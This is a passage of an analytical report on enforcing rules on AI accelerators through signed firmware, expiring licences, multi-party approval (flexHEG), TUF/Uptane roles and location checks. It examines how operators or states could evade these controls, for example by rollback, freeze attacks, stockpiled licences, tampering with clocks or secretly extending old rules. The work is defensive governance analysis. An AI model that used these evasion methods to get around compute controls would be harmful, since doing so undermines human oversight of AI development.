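The faulty check was in the processor's ROM. A complete repair needs an update to the BIOS, the computer's start-up firmware, which computer manufacturers have to distribute. An operating system update alone isn't enough. Ubuntu's *CVE-2024-56161* describes a separate update to AMD's SEV firmware that supports attestation on repaired machines. A cloud customer could use attestation to avoid unrepaired servers, but an owner who wanted to exploit the flaw could choose not to install the new BIOS.

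More signers would not have helped. Suppose a chip accepts a rule only if five states have signed it, but its check has the same kind of fault. All five sign the same short value, so an attacker who finds another file with that value has five valid signatures for that file without stealing a key. A different error in go-tuf, a threshold of zero, had a similar result.

Open designs such as Caliptra make errors of this kind easier for outsiders to find, because anyone can examine the code. But if many companies build the same code into their ROMs, a mistake that everyone misses will affect all their chips.

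### Microsoft's expiring certificates

Keys are also hard to replace once machines are in use. Most Windows PCs and many servers were sold with Microsoft certificates from 2011, which their firmware uses to decide which start-up programs to trust. Two of these certificates expired in June 2026 and a third in October. Microsoft issued replacements in 2023, but then had to get them into the firmware of computers from many manufacturers.

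Each computer has a *platform key*, which usually belongs to its manufacturer. This key authorises changes to a list of *key exchange keys*, and the holders of those keys can change the lists of allowed and forbidden start-up programs. Microsoft's 2011 key exchange key could authorise new entries in the lists of programs but not its own replacement, so manufacturers had to sign the replacement with their platform keys before Windows could install it. Some computers also needed new firmware first, which manufacturers may no longer produce for old models.

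A computer that missed the change still starts, because PC firmware generally ignores the expiry dates of these certificates. It gradually loses protection, since Microsoft can no longer send it new start-up programs or additions to the forbidden list that depend on the new keys. This is sensible for PC owners who want to keep working, but the same behavior in AI chips would help an operator who wanted to avoid new rules.

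TUF's chain of root files lets a maker's root holders replace every key, including their own. Caliptra's fuse layout is less flexible. The fuses hold one hash of the maker's whole list of keys, plus revocation bits for four elliptic-curve keys, 32 LMS keys and four ML-DSA keys. With these fuses alone, the maker can retire a key but can't add one that wasn't on the list at manufacture. The maker therefore has to create every key a chip may need before selling it, and guard the spare keys for years.

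### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

The closest thing to a rule update in use today is software that reports where a chip is. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require its Fleet Intelligence tool for neoclouds (newer companies that rent out AI computing) outside the United States. Customers use the tool to verify the identity and location of their GPUs for audits by the US export-control agency. It already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

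A program on the customer's server sends data to Nvidia's cloud service, which uses attestation to confirm each GPU's integrity. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system estimates location partly from communication delays. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a server at a known place sends a request and gets the reply 2 milliseconds later, the machine that replied is at most 200 km away. An operator can delay the reply to make the machine seem farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster.

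The result is approximate, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delays. Voltgrid News cites an estimate by the research centre CSET that it is accurate to within about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shanghai, but not always from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city just across the strait. The GPU itself must also sign the answer, or an operator could leave an ordinary computer in the permitted country to reply for GPUs elsewhere.

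Fleet Intelligence reports on GPUs but doesn't control them. When Nvidia first described the software, it said the tool could not act as a kill switch, according to the hardware site 3dtested. Nvidia could not use it to turn off a smuggled GPU that it discovered in China. An operator could also remove the program from the server, and Nvidia would then see only that the reports had stopped.

US law does not yet require location checks on chips, but it may soon. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for adding the Chip Security Act and other chip-export measures to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that his was the last approval negotiators needed and that they expected to release the full text within days. Congress still has to pass the bill.

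The Chip Security Act might not change the chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic inspections of the buyer's site would count. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that an operator could move smuggled chips before a scheduled inspection. That seems right, and it is a reason to prefer surprise inspections or signals from the chips. But even the strictest option would only require a GPU to report its location, not to refuse any work.

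The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", Newsroom America reported. Nvidia's representatives had told Bill Foster the opposite, though never in writing. Nvidia's own tool is now strong evidence that tracking is feasible when customers cooperate. It is much weaker evidence that tracking would work on smugglers, who would have good reason to block or fake the reports.

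China has a different objection. In 2025, its internet regulator suspected Nvidia's chips of containing tracking functions and kill switches, though no law required either. A legal duty to report locations would confirm part of that suspicion, even if the method were public and could not disable the chips. Chinese buyers, and perhaps others, would then have another reason to prefer chips from elsewhere.

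### Which of TUF's protections chips lack

TUF checks a file only when a device downloads it, while secure boot checks a chip's firmware at every start, so it also catches changes made after installation. In most other respects, the checks in today's chips are narrower than TUF's.

| Protection in TUF | Nearest equivalent in chips | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of *t* out of *n* keys | Caliptra's maker and owner signatures | Other signers, and a free choice of *t* and *n* |
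| Separate roles for content and timeliness | None at start-up | A limit on what a thief can do with the maker's signing key |
| Replacement of root keys | Fuses that revoke listed keys | A way to add new keys |
| Version numbers, against rollback | Anti-rollback counter | An unlimited number of increases |
| Expiry dates, against freeze attacks | None at start-up | A trusted clock and an expiry date in the firmware |
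| Snapshots, against mixing files | Attestation of firmware and driver versions | Refusal by the chip itself |

The missing expiry date matters most for rules. A chip that has just started may have no network connection and no reliable clock, so it can't determine whether its firmware is a week old or five years old. It will run the firmware as long as the security version number is high enough. An offline TUF client with a reliable clock would at least detect a problem once its metadata expired.

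Attestation can partly make up for this, because an outside verifier has a clock and a list of current versions. It works when the operator needs something from the verifier. A cloud customer can refuse to send data to a GPU with outdated firmware, and the operator then loses business. A company that trains its own models in its own data centre has no such customer, and its chips would keep working even if they failed attestation.

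## The flexible hardware-enabled guarantees proposal: rules signed by several parties

With today's protections, an accelerator's owner can keep running old firmware indefinitely. Under the flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) proposal, a chip would accept new rules only if several parties had signed them, and it would shut down or do much less once its rules expired. Petrie and Aarne describe the update process in their technical report. In a companion report on international security, Aarne and Petrie discuss who should sign the rules and how long each version should last.

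### What the guarantee processor does

The guarantee processor would sit between the accelerator and the rest of the data centre and check the data and instructions that pass through. It could block a job that breaks the rules, or sign a statement that a job complied. Petrie and Aarne think the most promising place for it is the network interface controller, which connects accelerators to each other, because companies can already swap in a controller from another manufacturer. To guard against a backdoor, a chip could have three guarantee processors from different makers and do what at least two of them agree on.

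The processor doesn't have to enforce rules. An operator could use it only to prove claims, such as that a model took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Updates could then be voluntary, because each signed claim would include the version of the rules the chip had checked. If the rules have to bind operators who dislike them, the chip must be unable to run without the rules.

### Counting the signatures

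Petrie and Aarne give pseudocode for a chip that requires signatures from *k* of *n* approvers:

1. The chip computes the SHA-256 hash of the new firmware file.
2. It goes through the signatures that came with the file, skipping any signer who is not on its list or whom it has already counted.
3. It checks each remaining signature against that signer's public key and counts the signer if the signature is valid.
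4. It accepts the file as soon as it has counted *k* signers. If it runs out of signatures first, it rejects the file.

This code handles repeated signatures correctly. If *k* is three and a file arrives with two signatures from one approver and one from another, the chip counts two signers and rejects the file. But the code identifies signers by name, not by key, so if the same public key were listed under two names, its holder would count twice.

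The code does not check a file's version number, expiry date or intended chip type. Suppose the approvers signed version 12, which caps training runs at 10²⁷ FLOP, and later signed version 13, which lowers the cap to 10²⁶. An operator who prefers the old cap can give the chip version 12 again, and the chip will accept it because the signatures are still valid. The chip would also accept a version with no cap that the approvers had signed for use on only ten laboratory chips.

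| Attack | Result with the pseudocode alone | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Forging a rule | Fails unless the attacker can use *k* keys | The signature count itself |
| Rollback | Succeeds | A stored minimum version number |
| Freeze | Succeeds | An expiry date and a trusted clock |
| Mix-and-match | Succeeds if firmware and settings are separate files | A signed list of files that belong together |
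| Endless data | The chip tries to hash whatever it receives | A size limit on the download |
| Installing a file meant for other chips | Succeeds | A signed list of chip models or serial numbers |

Petrie and Aarne use the code to illustrate multi-party approval and deal with rollback and expiry elsewhere, so these gaps are not necessarily flaws in the proposal. But an engineer who copied the function would have to add the missing checks. Checks on version numbers, dates and chip models would be fairly easy to add. The approvers sign a hash of the whole file, so their signatures protect any fields written in it, and the chip only has to read those fields and act on them.

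### Licences that force an update

Aarne and Petrie generally assume that the guarantee processor has rollback protection, as chips with anti-rollback counters do today. Rollback protection still lets an operator put off installing version 13. A state could quietly delay its update until other states had installed theirs, and for a while it would be the only state able to break the new rules.

To prevent long delays, Petrie and Aarne suggest that chips need a regular *licence*, a signed message that lets a chip run for a limited time and specifies the oldest version it may use. Suppose a chip receives a 90-day licence on 1 March and the approvers publish version 13 the next day. The operator can keep using version 12 until 30 May. The next licence sets version 13 as the minimum, so the operator must install it or lose the use of the chip. TUF's timestamp also expires, but other software determines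 what happens then.

Shorter licences would bring new rules into force sooner but give operators more work. They would not require an internet connection, because a licence can arrive by any route. A *data diode*, a link that physically allows data to travel in only one direction, could bring frequent licences into an isolated data centre without letting any data out.

The chip could measure time with a secure clock or by counting its own processing cycles. With a cycle counter, an operator could save up permitted time by leaving chips idle, then use that time under the old rules. The operator might also replay an old licence to refill the counter, unless each licence had to include a fresh random number from the chip.

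Petrie and colleagues also describe *operating licences* that authorise a particular device or large training run, perhaps after an audit. A government could use them to respond to things a chip can't detect, such as a customer's plans for a model. It could also refuse licences for chips that an operator had reported missing, which would help reassure other states that nobody was secretly using those chips.

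This gives the issuer a lot of power over individual companies. Aarne and Petrie suggest accepting a licence from any one of several major states, so that a company loses the use of its chips only if all of them refuse. But then a single friendly state could keep a rule-breaker's chips running.

Other designs would build the licence check into the chip differently. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes *offline licensing*, a scheme from the research organisation RAND that would cut a GPU to 1% of its performance when its licence expired. The survey compares the scheme to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks features of Intel's processors.

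*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading the check over thousands of small circuits within the chip, each of which would stop working without a current authorisation. An attacker would then have no single part to disable. Each circuit would need about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use roughly 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on Nvidia's H100. However, the design fixes the public keys in permanent memory, so nobody could replace a stolen key or add an approver. It also relies on elliptic-curve signatures, which a large quantum computer could forge.

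### Changing the rules and changing the signers

Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring a supermajority to replace the whole system and a smaller majority to change a setting within an agreed range. With five approvers, for example, new firmware might need four signatures, while moving the training cap anywhere between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP might need three. A chip can easily check whether a number is within a range. But any three approvers could move the cap to either end at any time, so all five should be willing to accept both ends before they agree to the range.

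Setting a lower threshold for urgent security fixes would be harder, because a fix and a new restriction might both arrive as new firmware, and the chip couldn't distinguish between them.

An update can also change the list of approvers or the number of signatures required, so one country could start the scheme and others could join later without replacing the chips. TUF's root role allows similar changes but also requires signatures from the new keys. The proposal's pseudocode checks only the current signers, so a mistake in a new approver's key could go unnoticed until that approver tried to sign an update. If every approver had to sign each new version, that mistake would block all further rules.

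Changing the list of approvers should require at least as many signatures as any other change. If three of five approvers could change the list, they could remove the other two. A thief who stole three keys could also appoint new approvers and keep control of the chips even after the keys' owners discovered the theft.

### Everyone signs, but a majority can extend

Aarne and Petrie propose a basic arrangement with three parts:

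- All approvers must sign each new version of the firmware or rules. Smaller states could share one signature.
- Each version states its own lifetime, for example three months. A chip locks down if its operator has not installed a new version by then.
- A majority of approvers can extend the lifetime of the current version.

The first versions might last only a month, so that the approvers could quickly correct mistakes. Lifetimes could lengthen as the firmware became more reliable, and shorten again if AI advanced so fast that the rules needed frequent changes.

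Without the option to extend, one approver could threaten to let every chip lock down unless the others met its demands. If a majority can extend, a failed negotiation leaves the old rules in force. With only three approvers, though, two could still pressure the third by refusing to extend.

The same option could let insiders carry out a freeze attack. For example, five approvers might all sign the stricter version 13, then three of them secretly extend version 12 for chips in their own data centres.

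One of several remedies Aarne and Petrie discuss is to require more signatures for an extension. If three of five approvers must sign, any three can extend in secret or lock all the chips by refusing to sign. If four must sign, a secret extension takes four approvers, but any two can lock the chips. With five approvers, the numbers needed for each abuse always add up to six, so making one harder makes the other easier.

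Inspectors could also have chips attest which version they are running. Rollback protection would stop an operator from installing version 13 for the inspection and then going back to version 12. But a state could move some chips to a secret data centre and claim they had been lost in transit.

A more ambitious remedy is to keep each approver's private key inside a separate guarantee processor, which would number everything it signed and refuse to sign two versions for the same period. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research. This remedy would work only if the approver had no other copy of the key and could not break into a device in its own building. Both conditions are hard to ensure when the approver is a major state. Petrie and Aarne point out that it is easy to prove something was signed, but proving that nobody signed it would probably require evidence from every device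 that holds the key.

Chips could instead require proof that an extension appears in a public log. The conspirators would then have to publish it where the other approvers could see it, or find a way to show their chips a false log.

### Vetoes or votes

If every approver must sign, each has a veto. This protects a state from rules that others design to harm it. But new restrictions must wait until the approver least worried about AI agrees, and adding more approvers makes the process slower.

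A veto could be especially harmful after a security failure. A state that had found a way around the rules on its own chips could refuse to sign the fix, or any other change, and remain the only state not limited by the rules. Aarne and Petrie think even the possibility of this could make enforced rules unacceptable to many important states.

The main alternative is a vote in which some states might have more votes than others. Blocking a rule that needs *k* of *n* votes takes *n* − *k* + 1 votes, so if a rule needed seven of ten votes, a state with four could block it alone. (Aarne and Petrie give the number as *n* − *k*, which is one too few.) A major state with too few votes to block a rule alone would risk the others voting together against it, for instance to make it share its technology, so it would probably insist on a veto.

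Voting would make it easier to restrain a state that was gaining too much power. States might accept voting if they did not know which of them would one day be outvoted. In my view the choice between voting and a veto matters most for repairs, because a veto is a reasonable way to prevent abusive rules, but a scheme in which one state can block the fix for a serious flaw seems very fragile.

### A permanent minimum, and rules that can only loosen

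States might accept being outvoted more readily if their chips could never become useless. A *baseline ruleset*, which Petrie and colleagues compare to a bill of rights, is a fixed, restrictive set of rules that a chip falls back on when its current rules expire. It might allow any computation in a small cluster with a slow connection to the outside, or let chips run particular models that the approvers had permanently declared safe.

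The drawback is that nobody can force operators to accept a correction to the baseline. If the baseline allows clusters of up to 64 chips, for example, and someone finds a way to link many such clusters without the chips detecting it, any operator could escape the current rules by letting them expire. Chips would also keep running a model that seemed safe when the approvers signed it but later turned out to be dangerous.

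The limit is hard to choose. Petrie and Aarne note that a generous baseline would leave little for the other rules to govern, while a very strict one would hardly differ from having no baseline. Better algorithms would also let a small cluster do more each year. Aarne and Petrie consider a baseline too difficult for early versions of flexHEG but think designers might add one later.

A *ratchet* would allow rules to become only more permissive. The simplest way to build one is to make updates voluntary, since operators would install only those that gave them more freedom. A ratchet would make rollback attacks much less useful to operators, because the older rules would be stricter.

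However, with a ratchet, the approvers cannot add a restriction when they discover a new danger, or force operators to fix a flaw in the original firmware. The initial rules would therefore have to be strict. Aarne and Petrie imagine that, after a major AI incident, new chips might block all large jobs except those on an approved list, which would grow over time. Few buyers would want such chips at first, so this seems plausible only if governments had already restricted the alternatives.

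### Dalrymple's criteria

David Dalrymple (davidad) developed the original flexHEG concept and set stricter requirements for it. In the talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) divides control between the owner and the governing authority. The owner should be able to trust that no future update will let the chip secretly leak or alter data. The authority should be able to block certain computations even if a foreign government is covertly helping the owner.

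Any such block would have to follow publicly disclosed rules, so that nobody has a secret way to shut down a company's service. Dalrymple makes an exception for some confidential data, such as the contents of safety tests. That exception could weaken the protection, because a hidden test might single out one company's model, and the company couldn't see why its model failed.

Dalrymple also wants the rules to be updatable perhaps every ten minutes, so that authorities could respond to an AI emergency. People couldn't fetch offline keys that often, so the approvers would need online keys for at least some changes, and online keys are easier to steal. Letting those keys change only a narrow set of emergency settings would limit what a thief could do with them.

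Another criterion is that an update should be able to rule out certain future rules forever. The approvers could then promise, for example, never to make chips report their location. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, concluded two months after the talk that this was probably not feasible in early versions. Engineers would need a precise definition of terms such as "backdoor", and a bottom layer of firmware that nobody could ever update, even to fix a mistake.

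They suggest that using the chips for verification, without forced updates, would probably best keep the spirit of the original idea. Operators could still make *binding commitments* by choosing a set of rules that they can't remove for a fixed time. Two rival states could each agree to do this if the other did, and renew their commitments well before they expired.

### Would states keep to enforced rules?

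Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask when a state would break an agreement. They give the agreement a value of 1 and assign 0 to both losing an AI race and a global catastrophe. Let *W* be the value of winning the race, *p* the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *q* the chance that the first state to break the agreement wins if there is no catastrophe. Breaking it pays if

*W* × (1 − *p*) × *q* > 1.

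With their example values of *W* = 1.5 and *p* = 0.1, a state gains by breaking the agreement only if *q* is above about 0.74. If other states would notice quickly and respond, *q* might be 0.6, which gives 0.81, so the state is better off keeping the agreement. If the state could build a long lead first, *q* might be 0.8, which gives 1.08, so it would gain by breaking the agreement.

Enforced rules could raise *q*. A state that secretly learned to bypass them could use its chips freely while its rivals' chips were still restricted. Under an agreement based only on verification, the rivals could respond at once. Aarne and Petrie therefore think verification would probably be more stable, provided it dealt with the dangers. But if the agreement collapsed, everyone would have unrestricted chips ready for a race.

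The result depends heavily on numbers that nobody can measure. The model also treats defeat by a rival as no better than a global catastrophe. States would probably prefer defeat, which would make breaking an agreement more tempting than it is in the model.

### Prototypes and criticism

No available chip has the full flexHEG system. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) set a goal of convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. A month later, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, described work on a proof of concept that would cost less than $5,000 per unit, mostly for the AI processor. They did not intend it to meet all the security requirements.

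An essay published by IFP, a US think tank, proposes a three-year programme costing about $30 million to produce a mature prototype, which industry would then have to turn into a product. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in flexHEG hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development, counting from when a manufacturer starts work. If a manufacturer started now, this would happen some time between 2030 and 2034. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that older chips would meanwhile keep running with few or no guarantees, and argues that flexHEG should be one layer of protection among several.

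*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* is more sceptical about shared control. It rates schemes in which several parties must sign before a training run can start as "speculative", its lowest level of readiness, and says that no prototype exists. It leaves open how to manage the keys, who should choose the signatories and what happens when one of them does not respond. Letting a majority extend the current rules partly answers the last question, because the chips keep working without the missing signatory. It would not help a developer who needs that signatory's approval for a new training run.

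The survey also warns that a single guarantee processor creates a single point of failure, and that nobody has published how much an accelerator would slow down if all its data passed through such a processor. Retrofitted parts might reach data centres sooner, but an attacker could probably separate them from the accelerator more easily.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes verifying a cluster's activity without a processor that both sides trust. Equipment outside the chips would record hashes of the cluster's traffic, using existing parts such as passive splitters for optical fibre. The design is still conceptual, though its authors estimate that off-the-shelf hardware could handle the output of a cluster with 100,000 GPUs. People outside the data centre would handle enforcement, which would avoid the problem of who signs rule updates.

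## Applying the two frameworks to AI accelerators, role by role

Aarne and Petrie discuss who should approve rules for AI chips and how long each version should last, but they do not divide signing into separate roles as TUF does. No proposal found so far applies TUF or Uptane to chip rules in detail. The following design is this report's own illustration, and its numbers are only examples. It assumes five approvers, each a state or a group of states, and chips with guarantee processors.

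### Who would sign what

| Role | Who signs | Signatures needed | Keys | File valid for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The five approvers | 4 of 5 | Offline | 2 years |
| Targets | The five approvers, with separate keys | 4 of 5 | Offline | 2 years |
| Snapshot | The approvers' technical agencies | 3 of 5 | Offline | 90 days |
| Timestamp | Five renewal services, one per approver | 2 of 5 | Online | 30 days |
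| Director | A joint licensing office | 1 | Online | 90 days |

Changing a rule takes four approvers, who sign a new targets file. Keeping the current rule in force takes only three agencies, which must renew the snapshot before it expires after 90 days. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority extend a rule, and this arrangement does so without adding anything to TUF. Confirming that nothing has changed takes two of the renewal services, whose servers sign a new timestamp every day.

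In ordinary TUF, one timestamp key is usually enough. But if chips stop working when the timestamp expires, the holder of a single timestamp key could stop every chip by not signing a new timestamp. If five services each held a key and the threshold were two signatures, four services would have to stop signing to have the same effect. Uptane's objection to extra online keys doesn't apply here, since the keys would be on separate servers in different countries.

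The chip maker would have a delegated role for signing the accelerator's ordinary firmware. It could not sign rules, and it could not sign the guarantee processor's firmware, because that firmware could switch the rules off. The approvers would list the guarantee processor's firmware in their own targets file after independent builds of it had matched.

The Director would have less power than in a car. It could only grant exceptions to the standard rule, such as a higher training cap for a company that had passed an audit, and only from a list that four approvers had signed. When an exception expired, the chip would return to the standard rule. An intruder in the licensing office could at worst give every operator the loosest exception on the list. Every chip would have to do full verification, because partial verification would let a thief with the Director's key set any rule.

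The operator would sign nothing. Uptane's guide mentions that a third party could overwrite an ECU's root metadata and switch the vehicle to the third party's own repositories, unless the carmaker keeps Uptane's code and data in protected hardware. That protection is essential on an AI accelerator, because the operator possesses the chip and has a reason to overwrite its root metadata.

### One rule update on an air-gapped cluster

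Suppose version 12 of the rules caps a training run at 10²⁷ FLOP, and the approvers want version 13 to lower the cap to 10²⁶. One of the clusters the rules cover has ten thousand chips and is *air-gapped*, meaning it has no outside network connection. The operator brings in files on a disc once a week.

1. On 1 March, one approver circulates a draft. Each of the five has its own staff read the text on separate systems and test it on real chips.
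2. On 20 March, four approvers sign a targets file with the rule's hash, its release counter and the chip models it covers. Three technical agencies sign a snapshot that includes the hash of this targets file.
3. A public log records both files the same day, and the renewal services start signing timestamps that list the new snapshot.
4. On 27 March, the operator carries the files in. A server inside the cluster passes them to the chips.
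5. Each chip checks the time, then the root, timestamp, snapshot and targets files, and then the proof that the log contains them. It accepts version 13, stores 13 as the lowest version it will run and applies the new cap.
6. Each chip signs an attestation that includes the rule's hash. The operator takes these out with the next delivery, and the licensing office compares them with its list of ten thousand serial numbers.

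Version 13 also has to specify what happens to work in progress. A training run that has already used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP when the rule arrives is over the new cap. The chips could stop it at once, stop it after it saves its results, or let it finish. Uptane's guide leaves a similar question open for a car that receives a government command while moving.

The server inside the cluster resembles the local *controller* in a design for small connected devices. *ASSURED* (Asokan, Nyman and colleagues, 2018) argues that TUF and Uptane don't suit large groups of devices that can't communicate directly with their maker. It adds a controller that approves each update for its own devices and collects signed proof that they have installed it. An air-gapped cluster also needs local delivery and signed proof of installation. But the controller in ASSURED is a trusted party, whereas the cluster's server would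 belong to the operator, so it should pass on rules without being able to approve them.

If the operator leaves version 13 outside, the chips keep using version 12 for a while. The last timestamp that lists the old snapshot dates from 19 March and expires on 18 April. All later timestamps list the new snapshot, so the operator can't use them without installing the new rule.

An operator with help from two renewal services could get fresh timestamps for the old snapshot. If the agencies last renewed that snapshot on 1 March, this would work until the snapshot expired on 30 May. Three approvers acting together could also renew the old snapshot, secretly keeping version 12 valid until its targets file expired, up to two years later.

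### Thresholds for five approvers

The threshold for a new rule has to balance two risks: a thief who collects enough keys, and approvers who don't sign. Suppose each key has a 5% chance of theft in a year, and each approver has a 10% chance of being unavailable or refusing when an update needs its signature. If all these events are independent, the chances are:

| Signatures needed | Chance that a thief can forge a rule | Approvers needed to block one | Chance that an update is blocked |
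|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 3 | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2 | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 1 | 41% |

For three of five, the chance of forgery is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116.

The three terms are the chances that a thief has exactly three, four and five keys. The other figures are sums of the same kind.

Requiring four signatures instead of three makes forgery about 39 times less likely but a blocked update about ten times more likely. Requiring all five further reduces the already tiny risk of forgery, but blocks two updates in five. Four of five therefore seems a reasonable threshold for new rules, provided fewer signatures are enough to keep the old rule in force while the approvers debate a new one.

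More approvers could reduce both risks. Uptane's guide gives five of eight as an example for root keys. With the same probabilities, five of eight would allow forgery about 0.0015% of the time and block about 0.5% of updates, both lower than with four of five. The difficulty is finding eight independent approvers who can agree on a text.

Shared equipment can undo most of this protection. Suppose three of the five approvers buy the same model of signing device, and there is a 1% chance that someone finds a flaw that exposes every key in it. With a threshold of three, the chance of forgery rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%, because the flaw alone exposes enough keys. With a threshold of four, it rises from 0.003% to about 0.1%, because the thief still needs one of the other two keys. The effect would be the same if several approvers used the same program to display and sign rules, or the same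 cloud company to host their systems.

Political pressure makes approvers' refusals correlated. If three of the five approvers are allied, always decide together and refuse 10% of the time, a threshold of three blocks 10% of updates instead of 0.9%. A threshold of five blocks 27%, compared with 41% for independent approvers, because the three allies refuse the same updates. But the alliance could also demand something in return for its signatures, which the probabilities in the table don't account for.

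### When the owner prefers the old version

A car can still drive after its update files expire, but its owner normally wants the repair. The operator of an accelerator may want to keep an old rule indefinitely. The Update Framework's principle that trust should expire if nobody renews it therefore works for accelerators only if an expired rule has consequences for the operator.

Some proposals treat these consequences as the main purpose of the system. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes expiring licences as a "pause button" that governments or a treaty body could use to halt large AI projects. These bodies could also withhold licences if a chip moved to a forbidden country or export controls changed. But a signer could also hurt a competitor by withholding its licences, without having to forge or publish anything.

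The harm depends on what a chip does when its rules expire. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) mentions two options, shutting down and running at reduced capacity. The chip could also switch to a permanent, restrictive set of fallback rules.

| When the rules expire | What the operator can still do | What signers gain by staying silent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
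| Chips lock | Nothing | Power to stop all services | One failed delivery causes an outage |
| Chips slow to 1% | Small jobs | Almost as much | A very large operator keeps useful computing power |
| Fallback rules apply | Whatever the fallback allows | Power to stop large training runs | Nobody can force a repair of the fallback |

Slowing the chips is less effective the more of them an operator has. Suppose each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Ten thousand chips would take about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP at full speed and 79 years at 1% of full speed. A million chips slowed to 1% would still reach it in about 290 days. A limit on how many chips can work together would avoid this weakness, unless the operator found a way around the limit.

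Aarne and Petrie suggest treating research chips differently from deployment chips, which run finished models for customers. If deployment chips had fallback rules, the approvers could keep a veto over research chips without being able to shut down hospitals or banks. This seems the best available option, but it requires a reliable way to stop operators from doing research on deployment chips.

Operators could also keep a reserve of licences in case the signers stopped issuing them. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) lists such stockpiling as an attack, because chips with saved licences would keep running after regulators had decided to halt them. The approvers can choose how many days the reserve lasts, but a reserve that protects an operator from a 60-day gap in signing also lets it ignore a new rule for 60 days.

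### Telling the time without a network

Expiry dates work only if the chip knows the date. Petrie's 2024 design avoids this problem by counting clock cycles. A regulator signs a licence that lets one chip run for a set number of cycles. A licence for 10¹⁵ cycles, for example, would last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles per second. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until it receives another licence with a higher number.

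Petrie suggests recording used licences in spare fuses so that operators can't reuse them, but estimates that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of unused bits. With 100 bits and one bit per licence, each licence would have to last at least 18 days for the chip to work for five years.

Petrie and Aarne include a reliable real-time clock among the requirements for a guarantee processor. The operator can interfere with this clock or let its battery run out. If the chip then restarted from the last time it had stored, the operator could keep a rule from expiring by cutting the power whenever its expiry approached. Ordinary drift hardly matters when files are valid for 30 days, since a clock that drifts by 20 parts per million is wrong by only about ten minutes after a year.

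After losing power, the chip should therefore ask for the time again. The operator could carry the messages between the chip and a time service like Uptane's original one, which signs the chip's random number together with the current time, *T*. If the chip's own counter shows that *d* days passed between the request and the answer, the true time when the answer arrives is between *T* and *T* + *d*, because the service must have signed between those two events. If the chip sets its clock to *T* + *d*, an operator who delays the answer gains nothing, since a longer delay only makes the rules expire sooner.

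On the example cluster, with one delivery a week, this exchange could take a week or more. Until then, the chip would have to stay locked or use its fallback rules. A chip that kept using its old time would be open to the freeze attack that Lorch and colleagues found in Uptane. Operators would therefore have good reason to maintain the batteries.

If a single key signed the time, a thief who stole it could make every rule appear to have expired, as in Uptane. If each of the five renewal services signed the time and the chip took the middle value, a thief would need three keys to move the clock outside the range of times signed by the uncompromised services.

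### Different terms for different customers

The Director can give each device its own instructions, so on AI chips it would let the licensing office treat companies differently. Even if the office could grant only approved exceptions, it might always grant them to companies from friendly countries and never to their rivals.

Nvidia's location checks already set different terms for overseas customers. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported that the company announced them while its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was preparing for questions from Congress about export controls. *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that Nvidia will also send inspectors to check chips on site. The case shows how easily pressure from one government can lead to separate treatment for foreign buyers, though there may be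 good reasons to check them more closely.

The safest arrangement would be to send every chip the same files, as Uptane's Image repository does, and let each chip use its model and cluster size to work out which part applies to it. Nobody could then send one company a different rule. Exceptions would still have to name particular chips, so the licensing office should publish each one with its reasons. A company that thought the office had treated it unfairly could compare its case with others. Publishing exceptions would also reveal who had received them, which some companies and most armed forces would prefer to hide.

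### Signers under one government's orders

Even if an approver's key is safe from thieves, the approver's own government might force them to use it. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) warns that governments might force software makers to sign harmful updates for particular users. The designers of Sigsum, a system of public logs for signatures, give the FBI's 2016 dispute with Apple as an example. The FBI wanted Apple to sign special software for one iPhone, and Apple challenged the order in court.

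Suppose one government can give orders to *k* of the *n* signers. It can't forge a rule if the threshold *t* is greater than *k*. It can't block one if the remaining signers can reach the threshold without it. Both conditions hold only if

*k* < *t* ≤ *n* − *k*.

If the government controls one of five signers, any threshold from two to four prevents it from making changes alone or blocking them. If it controls two, only a threshold of three prevents both. If it controls three, no threshold can. The design above requires four of five signatures for a new rule, so a government with influence over two signers could block changes but not make them alone.

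Counting the countries that approvers belong to isn't enough to find *k*, because an approver that keeps its key with a foreign cloud company, or depends on another state for its defence, may not be free to refuse an order.

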